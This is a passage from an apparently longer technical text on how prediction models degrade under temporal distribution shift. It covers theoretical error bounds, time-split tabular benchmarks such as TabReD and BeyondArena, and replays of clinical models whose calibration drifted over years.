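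An ensemble reduces one part of the error and leaves another untouched. Let b be the error that all the models share because the world has changed since their training data. Each model also has an error of its own, with mean zero and variance v, for instance from the random choices made in training. If the correlation between any two of these individual errors is ρ, the average of M models has an expected squared error of

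b² + ρv + (1 − ρ)v/M

Only the last term shrinks as M grows. The middle term is usually positive, because models trained on the same rows also fit the same quirks of that sample.

Suppose several house-price models all predict $30,000 too low on average because prices have risen, and their remaining errors are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Ignoring the variation in prices that nobody could predict, one model has an RMSE of about $36,100, an average of ten has about $30,700, and an average of a thousand still has just over $30,000.

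In the training year, when b was zero, the single model's RMSE was $20,000 and the ensemble's was $6,300. The ensemble is more accurate in both years, but its RMSE rises by about $24,300, compared with $16,100 for the single model. Someone who looked only at the increase in RMSE would conclude that averaging had made the predictions less robust.

Different types of model can have biases in opposite directions, which partly cancel when their predictions are averaged, but drift often pushes the biases the same way. In the example with y = x², both the line and the trees predict values that are too low for every x between 1 and 2. The average of their predictions has a mean squared error of 1.89, which is better than the trees alone (2.53) but worse than the line alone (1.34). Adding models trained on newer rows can reduce b, although that is closer to retraining than to averaging.

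### General bounds on the error in a later period

The calculations so far depend on a known curve or a known rate of drift. Learning theorists have tried to say something about any pair of distributions. The best-known result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers binary classification, with a source distribution for training and a target distribution for use. For every model h in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers,

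target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

plus a term for sampling error. Here ½d is the largest change between the two distributions in how often any two models from the class disagree. It can be estimated without outcomes. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both distributions that any single model in the class can achieve. It is large if concept shift has made it impossible for one model to do well in both periods, and nobody can calculate it without outcomes from the new period.

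Suppose the lender's model misclassifies 9% of the 2023 loans. The rate at which two models disagree changes by up to 15 percentage points between the years, and the best single model for both years is wrong on 9% of the 2023 loans and 11% of the 2024 loans. The bound on the lender's 2024 error is then 9 + 15 + (9 + 11) = 44%. In the earlier advertising campaign example, a lender that predicted repayment for everybody would have been wrong only 11.6% of the time.

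A harmless column can make the bound useless. If application numbers rise over time, a model that classifies by application number alone can perfectly separate the 2023 rows from the 2024 rows. That model and one that always predicts repayment disagree on every row from one year and on none from the other, so ½d reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. This happens even if the lender's own model doesn't use the application number.

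### Bounds for gradual drift

Another line of work considers data that change a little with every new row. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) gives upper and lower bounds on the error a learner can achieve. The upper bound falls as examples accumulate, then levels off at a value that depends on the speed of drift and the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible the class of models is.

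Barve and Long show in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that a learner can come within ε of the best model in its class only if the change per example is at most on the order of ε³/d, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If the target is a fixed, noise-free function of the features, so that only P(X) drifts, the tolerable change is on the order of ε²/d, which is ten times as large when ε = 0.1 and the constants are equal.

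Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measure drift by its effect on the models' errors. Their discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in expected loss for any model in the class. Suppose it is at most Δ between consecutive examples. A model trained on the last m examples then has, with high probability, an excess error over the best model in the class of at most

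C√(d/m) + (m + 1)Δ

where C is a constant that depends on the loss, the class and the required confidence. The two terms play the same roles as the variance and the bias in the window formula. The best m is proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3), so more flexible models need more history. The resulting bound is roughly proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3), which means that drift has to slow down eightfold to halve it. It does not fall to zero however many rows there are.

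For a lender with 100,000 loans a year, Δ = 0.0000001 means expected losses can change by at most one percentage point over a year. A linear classifier with 20 features has a VC dimension of 21. Even if C were only 1, the best window would be about 81,000 loans, and the bound on the excess error would be 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the maximum drift over the whole year. The result is more useful for showing how the window should change with the amount of data and drift than for setting its length.

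### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

These formulas require an upper limit on the rate of drift, which a lender rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose the window without one. Their algorithm starts with the newest row and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the latest r rows with the latest 2r rows and finds the largest difference in average loss for any model in the class. If sampling error could explain the difference, the window doubles again. If not, the data must have drifted, and the algorithm stops at r rows.

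The error is provably within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. The proof assumes that the rows are independent and that the largest difference can be calculated, which is difficult for many kinds of model. It also requires knowing how quickly sampling error falls as the window grows. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) replaces this last requirement with an estimate from the data, for the narrower problem of estimating how often each category occurs.

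The same trade-off applies to the rows used to compare models. If a lender validates on only last month's loans, its estimate of a model's error is noisy, but using five years of loans makes the estimate outdated. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) choose the validation window by comparing each window with all the shorter ones, then pick the best of several models in a knockout tournament. If conditions have been stable for K periods since a sudden break, their estimate is, up to a logarithmic factor, as accurate as if the lender had known K and used exactly those periods.

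Both methods aim at the current distribution. If the lender trains in January and uses the model until December, neither accounts for the drift during those months.

### Bounds for covariate and concept shift together

In some older bounds, the term for concept shift compares the old and new outcomes at the same feature values. This fails if the new data include values that never occurred before, because there is then no old outcome to compare. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid the problem by matching each new row with old rows that have similar features. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, develop the idea further. Their bound applies to regression as well as classification:

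target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt

S_cov is essentially the average distance between the features of matched rows, and S_cpt is the average distance between their outcome distributions. L limits how fast the loss can change with the outcome, L′ limits how fast it can change with the prediction, and L_h limits how fast the model's prediction can change with the features. The limit L_h excludes ordinary tree models, whose predictions jump at every split, so the bound does not cover the most common models for tables.

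In one test, a small neural network trained on 60 enzyme families predicted the stability of mutated enzymes from 120 others. The error bounds were mostly just above the actual errors. On a set of images in different styles, the bound was looser but still followed the trend of the errors. Neither test involved change over time.

The example with y = x² shows why a valid bound may be a poor forecast. With absolute error as the loss, L and L′ are both 1. When the range of x moves from 0–1 to 1–2, S_cov is 1 and S_cpt is 2. The straight line has L_h = 1 and a source error of 0.06, so its bound is 3.06, while its actual error on the new data is 1. The quadratic model is exactly right in both years, but its L_h is 4 over the whole range, so its bound is 6. The better model has the higher bound because the bound must hold for every model and every relationship with the same values of L_h, S_cov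 and S_cpt, including the least favorable. S_cpt is well above zero even though there is no concept shift, because matched rows have different values of x.

Noise causes a similar problem when S_cpt is estimated from data. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default in both years, whatever their features. Two matched borrowers then have different outcomes 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so the estimate of S_cpt is about 0.18 even though nothing has changed. Chen and Xia show that the unpredictable part of the outcomes limits this overestimate, but in lending that part is large. Estimating S_cpt also requires outcomes from the new period, and a lender that has those can measure its model's error directly.

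## Benchmarks that split the same data by time

Researchers can measure the error directly with one table that has a date column. They keep the features and the numbers of training, validation and test rows the same, and change only the rule that assigns rows to the three sets. If a model does worse under a time-based split than under a random one, neither a smaller training set nor different columns can be the reason.

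A random split can give a model information that it would never have in use. One popular dataset records how many shared bicycles people rented in each hour of 2011 and 2012. After a random split, a model may have to predict the rentals at 5 p.m. on a day when the training set includes the counts for both 4 p.m. and 6 p.m., although in real use the 6 p.m. count would not exist yet.

### TabReD

Rubachev and colleagues first checked how many of 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks could be split by time. Eleven had some form of leakage, 13 were synthetic or had no traceable source, and 25 were not really tables (some were flattened images, for example). Among the datasets without such problems, they judged that 53 came from data collected over time and so might contain drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to check. California Housing, a standard test for regression, is typical of the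 datasets that cannot be split by time, because its house prices all date from the 1990 census.

Some of the leaks favored particular models. In a dataset of Facebook posts, the same post appears several times at different ages, and the task is to predict how many comments it will get. The retrieval-based model TabR did extremely well on a random split because it could look up the same post in the training set.

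TabReD has eight datasets, all with timestamps. Four come from Kaggle competitions and four from prediction systems in use at the technology company Yandex, according to Rubachev and colleagues. The median number of features is 261, compared with 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks. The table shows three models' scores on the standard time-based split, measured by AUC for the first three datasets (higher is better) and RMSE for the rest (lower is better). MLP-PLR is an MLP that first turns each numerical feature into a learned vector.

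| Dataset | Target | Rows | Features | XGBoost | MLP-PLR | TabR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesite Insurance | Customer buys a policy | 224,000 | 296 | 0.9601 | 0.9621 | 0.9487 |
| Ecom Offers | Shopper redeems a discount | 106,000 | 119 | 0.5763 | 0.5957 | 0.5943 |
| HomeCredit Default | Borrower defaults | 381,000 | 696 | 0.8670 | 0.8568 | 0.8501 |
| Sberbank Housing | Sale price of a Moscow home | 20,000 | 387 | 0.2419 | 0.2438 | 0.2820 |
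| Cooking Time | Time to prepare an order | 228,000 | 195 | 0.4823 | 0.4812 | 0.4828 |
| Delivery ETA | Time to deliver groceries | 224,000 | 225 | 0.5468 | 0.5527 | 0.5514 |
| Maps Routing | Travel time by car | 192,000 | 1,026 | 0.1616 | 0.1616 | 0.1639 |
| Weather | Temperature | 605,000 | 98 | 1.4671 | 1.5177 | 1.4666 |

Many of the differences between models are small. On Cooking Time, for example, MLP-PLR beats XGBoost by about 0.2%. An evaluation choice that moves scores by one or two percent can easily change which model looks best.

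To see how much the split matters, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-based splits of each dataset by sliding a window along the dates, and three random splits of the same sizes. They trained XGBoost, MLP, MLP-PLR and a version of TabR with 15 random seeds on each split. Scores were generally worse on the time-based test sets, and they varied more between runs, especially on Sberbank Housing, Delivery ETA and Ecom Offers.

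The rankings changed too. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on the time-based splits than on the random splits for six of the eight datasets, all except HomeCredit Default and Maps Routing. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to drift, and that the trees may do well on random splits partly by exploiting leakage over time. Suppose a grocery service was short of couriers one Tuesday. Recent delivery times are among the features, so a tree can isolate that day and learn that orders took longer. This helps it predict random test rows from the same Tuesday but not orders from the following month.

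But a smaller lead is weak evidence for this, because the two kinds of split have different test rows. If the later period is noisier, differences in RMSE shrink even when no model has become relatively worse. For example, if two models have mean squared errors that exceed the noise variance by 0.02 and 0.04, their RMSEs differ by 0.019 when the noise variance is 0.25 but by only 0.010 when it is 1. Noise alone would not put a worse model ahead of a better one, so changes in the order of the models are more informative. XGBoost still had the best average rank of any single model on the standard time-based split, at 2.9 compared with 3.8 for MLP-PLR, although an ensemble of MLP-PLR networks did better.

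### Retrieval-based models and the loans that became easier to predict

Retrieval-based models had beaten boosted trees on earlier benchmarks, but on TabReD they did worse than much simpler models. TabR did worse than a plain MLP on seven of the eight datasets, and ModernNCA did worse on five. On the eighth, Weather, only LightGBM did better than TabR.

Rubachev and colleagues give two possible reasons. Old rows may no longer be a good guide to new ones, and hundreds of noisy or overlapping features may make it harder to find rows that are truly similar. Comparing TabReD with earlier benchmarks cannot separate these reasons, because TabReD has both more features and later test rows. The random splits help because they keep the features the same. On those splits, TabR beat the plain MLP on Cooking Time and Homesite Insurance, and it beat XGBoost on Weather. Time therefore seems to account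 for at least part of the problem. *TabDivER* also found that, in six of these datasets, looking up similar rows often returned outdated ones.

Errors don't always rise as the data change. Rubachev and colleagues trained an ensemble of MLPs and tracked its errors through the test period, using disagreement among the MLPs as a rough sign of shift. On Homesite Insurance and Sberbank Housing, disagreement and errors rose together. On Cooking Time, errors were higher at certain times of day. On HomeCredit Default, the ensemble's results improved over time despite the shift.

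Their explanation is that later outcomes can be less noisy, and that a model trained on the later period would have done better still. The raw drop would then be negative and the retraining gain positive, but they did not train such a model, so the retraining gain is an assumption. The result could also have a simpler explanation, because they used the error rate to measure classification performance. Defaults are rare in this dataset, and a model that predicts repayment for everybody has an error rate equal to the default rate. If defaults fell from 3% to 2% of loans, that model's error rate would fall by a third, even though it identified no defaulters.

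### Which rows to hold out for validation

TabReD also splits the rows before the test period by date, training models on the older ones and using the newest only for validation. Cai and Ye argue that this makes the models look weaker than they are, because the newest rows are the most useful for training. They kept TabReD's test rows and changed only how the earlier rows were split, picking the validation rows at random. Scores improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 models, measured as increases in AUC or reductions in RMSE.

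The original split could have done harm in two ways, through training lag and through what Cai and Ye call validation bias. Validation bias arises when the validation rows are much closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are. The modeller then tends to choose versions of the model that do well in the near future but not further ahead.

To separate the two effects, Cai and Ye compared four designs using MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM. The table below illustrates the designs with a hypothetical lender that has loans from 2021 to 2023 and test loans from 2024. The scores are Cai and Ye's averages over the three models and eight datasets, relative to the design in the top row.

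| Training rows | Validation rows | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | baseline |
| 2021 | 2023 | +0.59% |
| 2022 | 2023 | +2.21% |
| 2022 | 2021 | +1.30% |

Moving the validation rows from 2022 to 2023 made the gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test, and improved scores by 0.59%. Using newer training rows with the same validation rows added 1.62 points. ModernNCA gained the most, 2.19 points, which fits the idea that old rows hurt retrieval-based models most. Placing the validation rows before the training rows instead of after them lowered scores by 0.91 points, a smaller change than the gain from newer training rows.

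To justify choosing a model for 2024 by how well it predicts 2021, Cai and Ye compared the features on different dates using maximum mean discrepancy. They found trends and weekly or yearly cycles, and dates the same distance apart tended to differ by similar amounts. A model trained on 2022 that also works on 2021 has therefore withstood about a year of change. This reasoning would not hold after a sudden break. If the lender had changed its approval rules at the start of 2022, validating on 2021 would favor the versions of the model best suited to the old rules.

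The final protocol trains on the newest rows and validates on the oldest. It improved scores by an average of 2.18% over TabReD's original split, almost the same gain as random validation. Having the newest rows in the training set seems to matter much more than how the modeller picks the validation rows.

These averages depend heavily on two datasets. In the comparison that isolates training lag, training on newer rows reduced ModernNCA's RMSE on Sberbank Housing by 14%, and all three models improved by about 3% on Ecom Offers. Across the other six datasets, the average gain was about 0.03%, and all three models got slightly worse on Weather. The pattern was the same under the final protocol, where the average change on those six datasets was between −0.5% and +0.3% for the boosted trees, the retrieval-based models and TabM. TabM's AUC on HomeCredit Default fell from 0.855 to 0.829.

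Cai and Ye point out that Sberbank Housing and Ecom Offers are also the datasets whose rows are most unevenly spread over time. Their designs keep the number of validation rows fixed, so in these two datasets the same number of rows can cover very different lengths of time. The results show that holding out the newest rows can make predictions worse, but not that it usually does. The recommendation to validate on the oldest rows is even less certain, because without Sberbank Housing, all three models did slightly worse in the bottom row of the table than with training on 2021 and validation on 2023.

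The plain MLP's average gain of 3.50% under the final protocol needs particular caution because more than half of it came from HomeCredit Default. Its AUC there rose from 0.47 to 0.55, and both values are close to chance. Rubachev and colleagues had obtained 0.85 with an MLP on the same dataset. Cai and Ye had simplified the models' feature encoding to compare them on equal terms, and they consider the MLP's scores on this dataset too low for a meaningful comparison with other models.

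### Stability and rankings under the new protocol

The standard deviation of the scores rose by 154% on average with random validation, but by only 17% with the final protocol. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Cai and Ye pooled the results of three different splits with 15 seeds each for random validation, whereas the final protocol has just one split. The 154% therefore includes variation between splits as well as randomness in training. Including both is reasonable if a modeller relies on one random split, but someone who averages models from several random splits would see less variation.

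The average also gives a lot of weight to boosted trees, whose scores barely varied between seeds to begin with. XGBoost's standard deviation rose only from 0.0002 to 0.0003 on Homesite Insurance, but from 0.0005 to 0.0091 on HomeCredit Default, which is enough to change the ranking.

The new protocol only partly restores the position of retrieval-based models. ModernNCA's average rank was 4.9, ahead of MLP-PLR at 5.8 but behind TabM and all three kinds of boosted trees. TabR still ranked about eighth. ModernNCA and TabR gained 2.5% and 2.2% on average, close to the 2.1% to 2.4% for the boosted trees. So the choice of validation rows can explain some of the weak results in TabReD, but it held back most models, not just the retrieval-based ones. CatBoost had the best average rank, 2.1, which gives little support to the idea that boosted trees cope badly with later data.

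The sooner a company learns the outcomes, the more of this gain it can get. A restaurant knows its cooking times within hours, so its model can train on yesterday's orders. The lender learns its outcomes late, so to reduce the lag it has to train on the newest loans with reliable outcomes instead of reserving them for validation. Cai and Ye also gave the models an encoding of the date, which changes the inputs rather than the split.

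### BeyondArena

*Beyond IID* introduces a larger benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates. Of these, 103 suit random splits, 21 need time-based splits, and 18 need grouped splits, where the model has to predict for new groups, such as hospitals or customers. Seven of the 21 temporal datasets are also in TabReD, so the two benchmarks are not independent. TabReD's eighth dataset, Homesite Insurance, counts as a random-split dataset in BeyondArena, although Rubachev and colleagues saw errors on it rise over time.

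The temporal tests use a rolling design. For each dataset, the researchers chose a period that suits the application, such as a month. They trained on every row before a cutoff date, tested on the following period, then moved the cutoff earlier and repeated. They left out splits with less than half of the data for training. Using several test periods reduces the influence of any single unusual one on the result.

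On the temporal datasets, RealMLP, an improved MLP, had the best average rank after tuning and ensembling. Tabular foundation models, which the researchers did not tune, ranked lower. But temporal datasets also tend to be large, and foundation models had trouble with large tables of any kind. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the other datasets.

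To separate these effects, *Beyond IID* uses a regression to explain the rank of the best foundation model among 28 entries. On its own, a temporal split was associated with a rank 3.8 places worse. After controlling for dataset size and other properties, the difference was 0.18 places (p = 0.91), while having more than 100,000 rows was associated with a rank about eight places worse. Most of the model's apparent weakness on temporal data therefore comes from its weakness on large datasets.

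The confidence interval for the temporal effect runs from 2.8 places better to 3.1 places worse, so it does not rule out a real disadvantage for foundation models. Only nine of the temporal datasets have 100,000 rows or fewer, which leaves little data to separate the effect of time from that of dataset size. The regression also compares foundation models with other models on the same later rows, so the ranks would not show drift that harmed every model equally.

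### Does BeyondArena contradict Cai and Ye?

BeyondArena normally uses eight-fold cross-validation within the training data. For temporal tasks, the researchers divide the rows into eight blocks by date, train eight models, each with a different block held out for validation, and average their predictions. *Beyond IID* reports that this works better than choosing the eight groups at random. This seems to contradict Cai and Ye, who got better results from random validation than from TabReD's time-based validation.

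TabReD's split differs from BeyondArena's in keeping the newest rows out of training altogether. In BeyondArena, seven of the eight models train on the newest block. Random folds also put every row in the training sets of seven of the eight models. The newest rows therefore have about the same influence on the average either way, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of which rows are used for validation.

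BeyondArena's comparison is similar to Cai and Ye's comparison of random validation with their final protocol, where the averages were practically equal. The results by model type are also similar. In Cai and Ye's results, time-based validation was slightly better than random validation for linear models (+1.64% against +1.44%) and LightGBM (+2.14% against +1.73%), but worse for random forests (+2.17% against +2.50%). In BeyondArena, linear models and LightGBM benefited from time-aware folds, while ExtraTrees, a close relative of random forests, hardly changed. The two papers agree that a model should train on the newest rows, and neither gives a reason to prefer TabReD's original split.

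BeyondArena's evidence for time-aware folds is limited. The comparison covers only those three kinds of model and one test period per dataset, and it pools temporal with grouped data. With grouped data, random folds allow leakage between rows from the same patient or customer. Preventing this leakage, rather than respecting time order, could account for some or even most of the advantage.

Validation on time blocks also differs somewhat from later use. The validation rows all come after the training rows in only one of the eight folds. In the other seven, the model has seen data from after the validation block, and in six of those it has also seen data from before it. The validation scores may therefore overestimate next month's performance, even if they are good enough for choosing between settings.

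A modeller could also choose the settings on the newest rows and then refit a single model on all the rows. *Beyond IID* discusses this but does not test it. Refitting leaves no validation rows to show when training should stop, so the modeller has to reuse the number of training rounds from the earlier runs. One earlier comparison, on two types of model, found that averaging five models mattered more than whether the modeller refitted them on all the data.

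### Causes and longer periods

Comparing random and time-based splits of the same table measures the gap in performance but doesn't identify its cause. Suppose two lenders each get an AUC of 0.78 on a random split and 0.75 on a time-based one. At the first, rents have risen, so the same income now carries more risk, and newer data would help. At the second, many people apply several times within a few weeks. The random split puts applications from the same person in both the training and test sets, which inflates the AUC to 0.78, while 0.75 is the realistic figure. The second lender needs to correct its evaluation, and retraining on newer data may not help.

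The causes of a rise in errors are hard to investigate with public data. Yandex processed its four datasets before release, and Rubachev and colleagues anonymized some of them. Without precise information about the features, an outsider cannot easily connect the increase to, say, a new pricing rule or a change in how the company records delivery times.

These benchmarks also provide little evidence of how a model's performance changes over several years. Most of BeyondArena's test periods last days or months, because they represent the time until the next refit or until new outcomes arrive. The rolling design moves the split date, which can show that some months are harder to predict than others, but each model is still trained on everything up to the new date and tested immediately afterwards. To measure how a 2018 model's performance changes through 2024, researchers have to keep that model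 and test it on each later year.

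## Real records replayed year by year

Hospitals, insurers and statistics offices keep their records for years, so a researcher can fit a model to the rows from 2003, leave it unchanged, and test it on the rows from each year up to 2012. A lender with loans from 2015 to 2024 could run the same kind of test now instead of waiting nine years for new data. Because the records include the later outcomes, the researcher can also fit a new model to any later year and measure both how much the old model's performance drops and how much retraining helps.

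In a replay, unlike in real use, the researcher can train on outcomes that nobody knew at the time. Archived records also usually don't show what happens when people act on the replayed model's predictions. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that if a hospital uses a model to find high-risk patients and treats them successfully, some of the predicted events never happen, and the model seems to overestimate risk.

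### A scan of 242 medical outcomes

Many replays follow only a handful of outcomes, too few to show much about how common temporal shift is. Ji and colleagues therefore looked for it in 242 outcomes, using insurance claims from 2015 to 2020. The records, from the insurer Independence Blue Cross, cover more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The outcomes were 100 first diagnoses (such as type 2 diabetes), 100 abnormal lab results and 42 groups of procedures. At the start of each month, the models predicted whether a patient would have the outcome in the next three months, using what doctors, labs and pharmacies had recorded in the past 30 days.

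For each outcome and year, Ji and colleagues measured the retraining gain of a model trained on that year over one trained on the year before. The comparisons start in 2016 for lab results and procedures, but in 2018 for diagnoses, because a patient needs three years of earlier records to show that a diagnosis is new. This gives 1,010 tasks, each pairing one outcome with one year. A task counted as affected if the newer model's AUC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant. All the models were logistic regressions, which were about as accurate as gradient-boosted trees on the five most common diagnoses (mean AUC of 0.667 compared with 0.670).

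Ji and colleagues found a shift in 98 of the 1,010 tasks, or 9.7%. Their lists of affected outcomes give the following breakdown:

| Outcomes | Affected before 2020 | Affected in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 2 of 200 | 33 of 100 |
| Procedures | 2 of 168 | 10 of 42 |
| Lab results | 32 of 400 | 19 of 100 |
| All | 36 of 768 (4.7%) | 62 of 242 (25.6%) |

The overall figure of 9.7% is therefore an average of two very different situations. A model one year out of date almost never did noticeably worse at predicting diagnoses or procedures in the ordinary years, but in the first year of the pandemic it did worse on about a third of the diagnoses.

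Ji and colleagues found 781 features whose frequency differed between April to December 2019 and the same months of 2020. Office visits, emergency visits and routine screening fell, and telemedicine rose. Claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose, which suggests that the disease was as common as before but fewer patients saw a doctor about it.

Some of the 2020 gains would have been impossible at the time. The features include the calendar month, so a model trained on 2020 data could learn that few people had an eye examination or a colonoscopy in April. Nobody had such a model in April 2020, and by 2021 the pattern may have been out of date.

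In Ji and colleagues' results for headaches, the 2019 model's AUC fell from 0.638 in 2019 to 0.616 in 2020, a raw drop of 0.022. A model trained on 2020 reached 0.634, so the retraining gain was 0.018. But the amount of history the features covered mattered more than the age of the model. With features covering the past 365 days instead of the past 30, the 2019 model had an AUC of 0.678 in 2020, well above the new model with the shorter history. Retraining added another 0.014. The standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to the 2019 patients who most resembled those of 2020, lowered the original 30-day model's AUC from 0.616 to 0.611.

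### Three cases: a formula, a payment rule and a discharge

The largest group of affected lab results before 2020 reflected mostly a change in how labs estimated kidney function, rather than a change in patients' health. Labs use a formula to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and between 2017 and 2018 many labs in the data switched from the MDRD formula to CKD-EPI. The database stored the results under separate codes, so Ji and colleagues initially had six outcomes for low kidney function. A 2017 model for low MDRD results might correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function in 2018, but the prediction counted as wrong if the lab recorded the low value under the new formula.

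These six outcomes account for 10 of the 32 affected lab tasks before 2020. When Ji and colleagues merged them into one outcome, its frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1%, and the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 in 2018. A better definition of the target works immediately, whereas retraining would have helped only after the labs had produced enough results under the new code.

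The second case, inpatient consultations, is a genuine concept shift. According to Ji and colleagues, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, stopped paying for these consultations in March 2018. The share of patients in Medicare plans who had a consultation fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019, while the share among all other patients stayed at 0.4%.

The model had no column for Medicare, but it had columns for heart disease, which is much more common among Medicare patients. The consultation rate among patients with congestive heart failure fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, although heart failure was about as common as before. The 2018 model had an AUC of 0.741 in 2019, compared with 0.760 for the new model. Ji and colleagues tried to repair the old model by scaling down its predictions for heart patients in line with the fall in their consultation rates, but this lowered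 its AUC to 0.712. They suspect that the affected features interact with others, in which case one factor for all heart patients is too crude.

The third case is nursing care. Among patients who had left a nursing facility in the past 30 days, the share who received nursing care in the next three months rose from 16% in 2015 to 55% in 2016. Ji and colleagues think penalties for hospital readmissions may have led hospitals to send sicker patients to nursing facilities. Despite this large change, the old model's AUC in 2016 was only 0.012 below the new model's (0.931 compared with 0.944, with the difference calculated before rounding).

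The difference is small because these patients make up only 0.04% of the rows, and because their earlier rate of 16% was already about 46 times the average, so the old model probably ranked them near the top. The change mainly affected the probabilities. A well-calibrated model from 2015 would have given these patients an average probability of 16%, but the true rate was now 55%. A scan based on AUC will miss many changes of this kind.

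### Where the raw drop misleads

Ji and colleagues repeated the scan using the raw drop, which flagged 72 tasks. Only 37 of these were among the 98 tasks that had a shift by their definition, so the raw drop missed the other 61. In the remaining 35 flagged tasks, the newer model was not sufficiently better than the old one to count as a shift.

A drop in a model's performance from one year to the next can be a false alarm. The 2017 model for high prothrombin time, a sign that blood clots slowly, did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did no better. A shift can also be missed because performance doesn't drop. The 2019 model for colonoscopies had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, but the 2020 model did much better still. Between the two years, the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within three months had fallen from 1.2% to 0.8%.

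The 35 rejected flags are errors only for the purpose of deciding whether to retrain. A doctor who relies on the prothrombin model still gets worse predictions in 2018, regardless of the cause.

### Did 93% of tasks have an affected sub-population?

A model can become outdated for some patients without visibly changing the overall AUC. Ji and colleagues looked for such groups of patients in every task and found at least one in 93.0% of tasks, though that figure needs closer examination.

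For each row from the later year, they noted which model's probability was closer to the actual outcome. They then trained a decision tree to predict, from the features and the outcome, where the newer model would be closer. Finally, they applied the tree to test patients and compared the two models' AUC within the group it selected.

Defining a group of patients by outcome as well as age can help identify whom a change affects. For example, if doctors start screening for a cancer at age 45 instead of 50, an old model will miss the cancers that doctors now find among people aged 45 to 50, so the affected group is people of that age who receive a diagnosis. But choosing patients by their outcomes can also make two equally good models appear to perform differently.

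Suppose a table's only feature is a coin flip unrelated to the outcome, and 10% of patients have the outcome. By chance, the old model gives a probability of 10.1% for heads and 9.9% for tails, and the new model does the reverse. The new model is then closer to the truth for patients with tails who have the outcome and patients with heads who don't. If the tree selects exactly these patients, everyone in the group with the outcome has tails and everyone without it has heads. The old model's AUC in the group is then 0 and the new model's is 1, although neither model is better than chance across all patients.

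Testing on new patients does not solve the problem, because the tree uses their outcomes too. Two of the scan's other safeguards would not solve it either. The group may contain at most 75% of the rows, and this one contains half. The newer model must not be significantly better outside the group, and here it is worse. In practice, the two models share many informative features, which would make the effect far smaller. But a task could count with a difference of just over 0.01, provided the difference was statistically significant.

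The result also depends heavily on the search method. In a trial on the five most common diagnoses, decision trees found 14 affected groups, while logistic regressions and random forests found none. The logistic regressions were better than the trees, though, at predicting which model would be closer.

Running the same search on pairs of models trained on different patients from the same year could show how much of the 93% is an artefact, because any groups it found would be false alarms. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison for one outcome, training in self-care. The losses of the 2015 and 2016 models differed more than those of two models from 2016, so that shift was probably real. They did not report how often the whole procedure finds a group when there is no shift.

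The 93% is therefore best read as an upper estimate. Even where the groups are real, an insurer could not use them directly to decide which predictions to distrust, because a patient's group depends on an outcome that has not happened yet. The 9.7% figure does not have this problem because it compares the models on all patients.

### Ranking that holds while probabilities go wrong

The nursing case suggests that calibration can fail when AUC barely changes, and this pattern has also appeared repeatedly in longer replays. Van Calster and colleagues describe a replay in which Davis and colleagues used several kinds of model to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated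 the risk.

Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, it would have been 24% too high by the end. The average prediction may well have risen, because patients became older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven modelling methods on veterans' admissions, predicting the same kidney outcome and also deaths within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but lost calibration, and random forests and neural networks lost less than regressions. This may be because flexible models stay better calibrated when the mix of patients changes, though not when the risk of a given patient changes.

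The calibration of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, worsened over time. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

The model predicted higher mortality over time because patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But actual mortality fell, because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved and patients with the same risk factors became less likely to die. The improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients, which would have widened the gap between predicted and actual mortality.

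*Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives figures for two age groups in a national series of operations from 2002 to 2016. The table lists them below the results for all patients in the earlier series.

| Patients | Predicted / observed mortality, first year | Predicted / observed mortality, last year | Ratio, first year | Ratio, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2001–2011 | 5.6% / 4.1% | 7.6% / 2.8% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
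| Aged 70–79, 2002–2016 | 7.9% / 5.1% | 10.6% / 3.0% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Aged 80 or over, 2002–2016 | 14.2% / 8.9% | 15.0% / 4.4% | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The overestimate more than doubled within each age group, so a shift toward older patients cannot be the main explanation. Among the oldest patients, the average prediction hardly changed, and the overestimate grew almost entirely because deaths fell.

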